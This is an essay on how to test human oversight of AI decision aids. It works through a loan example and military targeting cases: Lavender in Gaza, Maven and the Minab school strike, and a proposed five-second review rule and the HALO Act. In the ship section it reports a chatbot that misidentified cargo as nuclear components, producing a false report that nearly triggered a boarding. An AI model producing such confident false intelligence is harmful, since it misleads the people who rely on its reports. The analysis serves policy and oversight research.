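Most parts of the complete test already appear in official or academic guidance. The EDPS asks organisations to give people enough time for review, show them examples of the system's failures in training, and consider "awareness checkpoints", short questions or simulated faults during work. It also describes a proposal that organisations publish the results of empirical tests of their oversight.

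Military testing comes closer to the required realism. US law defines an operational test of a weapon as a field test in realistic combat conditions to determine whether the weapon is effective when typical military users operate it. The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons also require an interface that trained operators can readily understand. Neither the law nor the rules set a minimum share of the system's errors that operators must stop in time.

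Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this, each of which needs a different comparison:

- **Handover:** people take over when the system fails. A tester has to measure whether they do so in time.
- **Error detection:** people find wrong outputs and decide whether to override them. This is the part that *d′* and the timely override rate measure.
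- **Synergy:** people and the system together do better than either alone. The hospital would need another group of radiologists without the aid, and the aid's own score.

Judging by the meta-analyses of Vaccaro and colleagues, many combinations of people and AI would fail the third test. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish checking single outputs in real time from work over longer periods, such as a developer watching for a gradual loss of accuracy. A radiologist who sees 20 scans a day may be unable to notice that the aid has become slightly worse, and testing only radiologists would not show whether anyone else would notice.

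The framework came out of a seminar in the summer of 2025. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report that participants proposed measuring how well people detect and override errors, how long they take to resolve a problem, and how the system performs with and without oversight. Participants also planned a software toolkit to make oversight testable. The seminar's legal working group pointed out that experiments cannot settle what counts as "sufficient" oversight, because setting that threshold requires a value judgement.

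A regulator that has made that judgement can turn it into a pass mark. Suppose a bank uses an aid for 100,000 loan decisions a year, the aid is wrong on 1% of them, and the regulator will tolerate 200 of these errors taking effect. Operators must then override 80% of the 1,000 errors in time. If they override only 42%, 580 errors take effect. To meet the limit, the bank could try to improve the operators' performance or cut the aid's error rate to about a third of 1%.

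The pass mark also needs a limit on needless overrides. Operators who reject 10% of good advice would reverse 9,900 correct decisions a year to stop 420 wrong ones, leaving customers far worse off than if nobody had checked. If both mistakes are equally serious, operators would have to reject less than about 0.4% of the good advice to do more good than harm. Sending each rejected case to a second reviewer would reduce the damage but would add more than 10,000 reviews a year.

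## Time for human judgement in AI-assisted targeting, 2023 to 2026

Armed forces that use software to propose targets have to decide how long people should spend checking each one. Unlike a bank's decision on a loan, a strike cannot be reversed. Press reports about Gaza, Iran and a Chinese ship describe how people checked such proposals between 2023 and 2026. Much of the detail comes from unnamed soldiers and officials. Reviewers could have missed some of the errors even with much more time.

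### Twenty seconds per name

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published six unnamed intelligence officers' account of Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Lavender produced tens of thousands of potential targets in the first phase of the war. Reviewers often spent only about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike, although the system was reportedly wrong in about 10% of cases. The officers said they mainly used the time to check that the target was a man. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, repeats the magazine's description of the reviewers as a "rubber stamp".

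The Israeli military disputed the account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict on what Lavender was, but both could be right about the review, because officers could complete a required independent examination in 20 seconds. Nobody has published the records that would help settle the matter, such as how long reviewers kept each file open and how many names they rejected.

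If the officers are right, the military chose the time limit. An air-defence crew may have only a minute because an aircraft is approaching, but there is usually more time to review a list of names. Suppose the list has 30,000 names and 3,000 of them are wrong. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review it in about 167 hours. At ten minutes per name, the review would take 5,000 hours, or about a month's work for 30 analysts. The analysts might catch some of the wrong names, for example by noticing that a phone had passed to a different owner, but they would catch few if the files contained nothing that contradicted the system.

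Even perfect identity checks would not have prevented all the civilian deaths. The Lieber Institute cites reports that the military accepted up to 20 civilian deaths when striking a low-ranking member of Hamas. Deaths within that limit followed from policy, so a test that counted only Lavender's mistakes would miss them.

### A school in the target database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation.

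The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays the Los Angeles Times' account of what went wrong. The US military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old.

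The part played by the Maven Smart System is less clear. Maven, made by the company Palantir, brings intelligence together and helps commanders to select and manage targets. Press reports make several claims about it, with different degrees of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Maven helped the military strike about 1,000 targets on the first day | Bloomberg's reporting |
| Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day | Earlier press reports |
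| Over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike on the school | Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, speaking to Bloomberg |
| Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target | Not publicly established |
| A person checked the intelligence behind this target before the strike | Unclear |

The officials listed AI alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts, so Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI is too strong. If the building was already in the database as a naval facility, Maven may only have ranked it or helped to schedule the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators had interviewed service members involved, so the unpublished findings may include more detail about who checked what.

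The reports also do not give a review time. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives 86 seconds each, but this is a poor estimate of how long anyone looked at the school, because many people can review targets in parallel and US Central Command, which ran the operation, had reviewed targets before the war began.

It is also hard to say when the time window opened. If the analyst's note counts as the first sign of the error, the military had more than six years to correct the entry. For a commander who could see only the target database, there may have been no sign at all, and an extra minute with the same entry would have changed nothing. One way to separate the two problems is:

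share of errors caught = share visible to the reviewer × share of visible errors recognised in time

Suppose ten entries in a target list are wrong, and only two show anything odd. Reviewers in a hurry might recognise one of these and catch 10% of the errors. With unlimited time they would still catch only 20%. To do better, they would need newer images or a link to the missing notes.

Getting those takes hours or days rather than seconds. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started this step for Minab. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven programme, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

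Software might catch some of these errors. Targeting experts have suggested automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, with any mismatch sent to a person. Keating reports that Palantir has since upgraded Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. Such checks could help with an outdated entry if the system has access to more recent information.

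### Nuclear parts that a chatbot imagined

Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that a false intelligence report circulated across the US military in spring 2026. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report.

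CNN's sources did not all confirm every detail. In the passage quoted by Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four sources described plans to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One person said the report "almost started a war". CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command did not immediately comment.

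If the account is accurate, this was a timely override, since officials looked more closely at the report shortly before the operation, found the mistake and cancelled the operation. That is encouraging, but one success can't show how often such checks work, and a false report that nobody caught would be less likely to reach the press in this form.

Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias, which is plausible, but he acknowledges that the public doesn't know exactly how the analyst used AI. The label would fit better if the analyst ignored a manifest that plainly contradicted the chatbot than if the manifest was ambiguous. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, points out that bad analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. In her view, AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see where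 the data came from.

The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Officers received the report in a familiar official format, and apparently nothing in it showed that a chatbot had identified the cargo. More time to read it would have helped them little, but a label giving the source might have prompted someone to check the manifest. Researchers could test this by giving officers the same false report with and without the label and comparing how many reject it.

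### "Control" or "judgement"

Governments have been negotiating over autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their group of experts keeps a draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the use of these weapons complies with international law. States should, among other measures:

- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements
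- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself
- test weapons in realistic simulations and train their operators
- provide understandable interfaces and reduce automation bias as far as possible

The draft includes no time limit and no method for measuring understanding. A state could also meet the second item with a self-destruct mechanism that no operator has to trigger.

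The draft would not cover the three cases above, at least as press reports describe them, because it applies to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a person intervening in those tasks. In Gaza and Iran people approved the strikes, and the chatbot in the ship case was not a weapon. An army could therefore comply with the whole text and still approve a name from a list every 20 seconds.

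The United States objects to the word "control" and prefers the Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". In March 2026 its negotiators proposed "good faith human judgement and care" for the draft. The Lieber Institute summarises their reasons. They say the laws of war already require people to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh the harm to civilians and take precautions. They argue that no single fixed standard can suit every weapon, since a system that shoots down drones may need less human input than one that searches for targets in a city. They also say fixed standards would hold back US forces while adversaries ignored them.

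The objection that control is not enough has some merit. US commanders could have withheld the missiles that hit Minab, so they had causal power in Sterz and colleagues' sense. They seem to have lacked epistemic access, because the record in front of them was wrong. But "good faith" would be difficult to test. A commander who sincerely believes a false record acts in good faith, and a reviewer can sincerely approve a name after a glance. "Care" is more promising, because a tester can check whether someone looked at the date of an image.

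The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. It has argued since 2021 that people who activate one don't know exactly what, where or when it will strike. It would ban weapons designed to target people and those whose effects users can't adequately predict, and restrict the rest. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC urged states in November to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

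The legal news service Jurist reports that the convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Decisions need consensus among the 128 member states, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

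A treaty could make the experts' phrases legally binding without making them easier to test. "Timely" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate" until someone sets a deadline or a pass mark.

### Five seconds before firing

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, has proposed an actual number. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Its argument has four parts:

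1. Driving studies suggest that people who take back control can't build even minimal situation awareness in less than about three seconds.
2. Their understanding improves until about seven seconds, after which extra time brings smaller gains.
3. In research on combat identification, delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse.
4. Five seconds is between the first two figures and well below the third.

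The rule would set a minimum time, so commanders could require more where many civilians were present. They could also waive the rule when operationally necessary, and some defensive systems would be exempt.

The driving research supports the idea that very short reviews are useless, but not the specific figure of five seconds. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, seven seconds was about enough to count cars, but not to judge their positions or speeds. Drivers also see the road directly and know what a car looks like, whereas someone reviewing a target may see only a symbol and a confidence score, and has to judge whether the computer identified the object correctly.

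The third step confuses delay in the data with delay in the decision. A position that is ten seconds old misleads people because the object has moved since. If the display keeps updating while an operator thinks, the information stays current. Waiting can still do harm, but the combat research, as the proposal describes it, measured the harm from old data, not from later decisions.

Experiments with decision aids are a closer comparison to targeting than driving is. People who supervised the RoboLeader convoy averaged about 7.5 seconds or more per decision and still accepted some wrong advice. If operators need a median of 8 seconds to assess a recommendation, with the log-normal spread used earlier for pilots (a log standard deviation of 0.5), 17% would finish within 5 seconds. A rule would have to allow about 18 seconds to give 95% of them enough time.

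Even 18 seconds would not ensure that operators understood what they approved. The Lavender reviewers reportedly took 20 seconds, four times the proposed minimum, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. A countdown delays approval but doesn't make people check anything. Buçinca and colleagues made participants think first, for instance with a 30-second wait, and they still followed almost half of the wrong suggestions.

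The rule also measures elapsed time rather than the attention each target gets. If ten recommendations reach one operator together, all ten countdowns end after five seconds, leaving an average of half a second for each. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring five seconds of separate review per target, but one operator could still approve up to 720 targets an hour, which is a very high number of lethal decisions.

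Americans for Responsible Innovation claims only that a minimum review time makes a remedy possible, not that five seconds would have prevented the Tornado accident. It also recognises that training and interfaces matter. The proposal is reasonable on those terms. It would outlaw a system that fires as soon as someone clicks on a recommendation they have had no time to read, but it would not have changed what reportedly happened in Gaza, Minab or the waters where the Chinese ship was sailing.

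### Lost tempo and incoming projectiles

The main military objection is that an opponent without such a rule could fire first. US officials already justify faster adoption of AI by the need to keep up with China or another adversary, according to a CNN passage quoted by Slashdot. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that some senior officers have reservations about moving so quickly.

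How much a five-second delay matters depends on how long the engagement lasts. The delay adds less than 1% to a strike that takes ten minutes to prepare, but it uses up a third of the time when a ship has 15 seconds to stop an attacker. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that US forces already cope with slow data links, and that even Aegis and Patriot supervisors get a few seconds. But if those windows are shorter than five seconds, the rule would lengthen them. Crews would then need a waiver in fast, confusing engagements, which is also when they are most likely to trust the computer too much.

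Defence against incoming projectiles is the clearest case for an exemption. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in less than a second, so a tank's protection system has to intercept it without human approval. The proposal would also exempt systems that shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, because their targets are objects already in flight and a five-second wait could kill the people the systems protect.

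The safety of an exemption depends on how well the computer recognises projectiles. If lawmakers had exempted every engagement with an "incoming missile", the Patriot crew would have lost the delay when they needed it, because the computer misclassified the Tornado as a missile. It would be safer to exempt only equipment built and positioned so that it can't easily hit an aircraft or a person.

### Tests that the HALO Act permits but doesn't require

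In June 2026, U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act). Under the bill, tests of AI-enabled weapons "may include" checking whether operators have "enough time to exercise judgment" and can reject or challenge recommendations.

The word "may" leaves the decision to the Pentagon. A separate list of what the tests "shall" include, such as realistic conditions with civilians present, omits operators' time and understanding. The Pentagon could therefore comply without measuring how long operators take to reject a wrong target or asking what they understood.

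Other parts of the bill would make such measurements easier. Weapons would have to keep records of target data and operators' actions, from which an investigator might calculate review times. Interfaces would have to be readily understandable and give feedback on the quality and sufficiency of the data. A display that met this requirement might have shown commanders that their image of Minab was seven years old. The Pentagon would also have to send Congress assessments of "effectiveness of human oversight" after significant operations, though the bill doesn't define effectiveness.

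The bill's exceptions could exclude some of the aids in this history. The design rules wouldn't apply to a system whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, which might describe Lavender, or to systems that aren't weapons, such as the analyst's chatbot. The bill also exempts systems used exclusively to defend against incoming munitions, if there is too little time for a person to authorise each shot and death or serious injury is not a reasonably foreseeable result. Patriot might not qualify because it can also engage aircraft. The exceptions do not list the section on testing, which suggests that testers could still examine how operators of exempt weapons respond.

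Neither the draft treaty text nor the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires anyone to measure operators' understanding or override time. The five-second proposal would set a delay but not measure how operators use it. Congress is considering other measures, but Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) judged in July, in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, that its efforts left important gaps in protecting civilians. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

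Replacing "may" with "shall" in the HALO Act would be a start, but the tests should also include some outdated database entries that look normal, and record whether operators ask for a newer image before they approve the strike. If testers planted only errors that a careful reader could spot, a unit could pass and still strike a school that its database listed as a naval facility.
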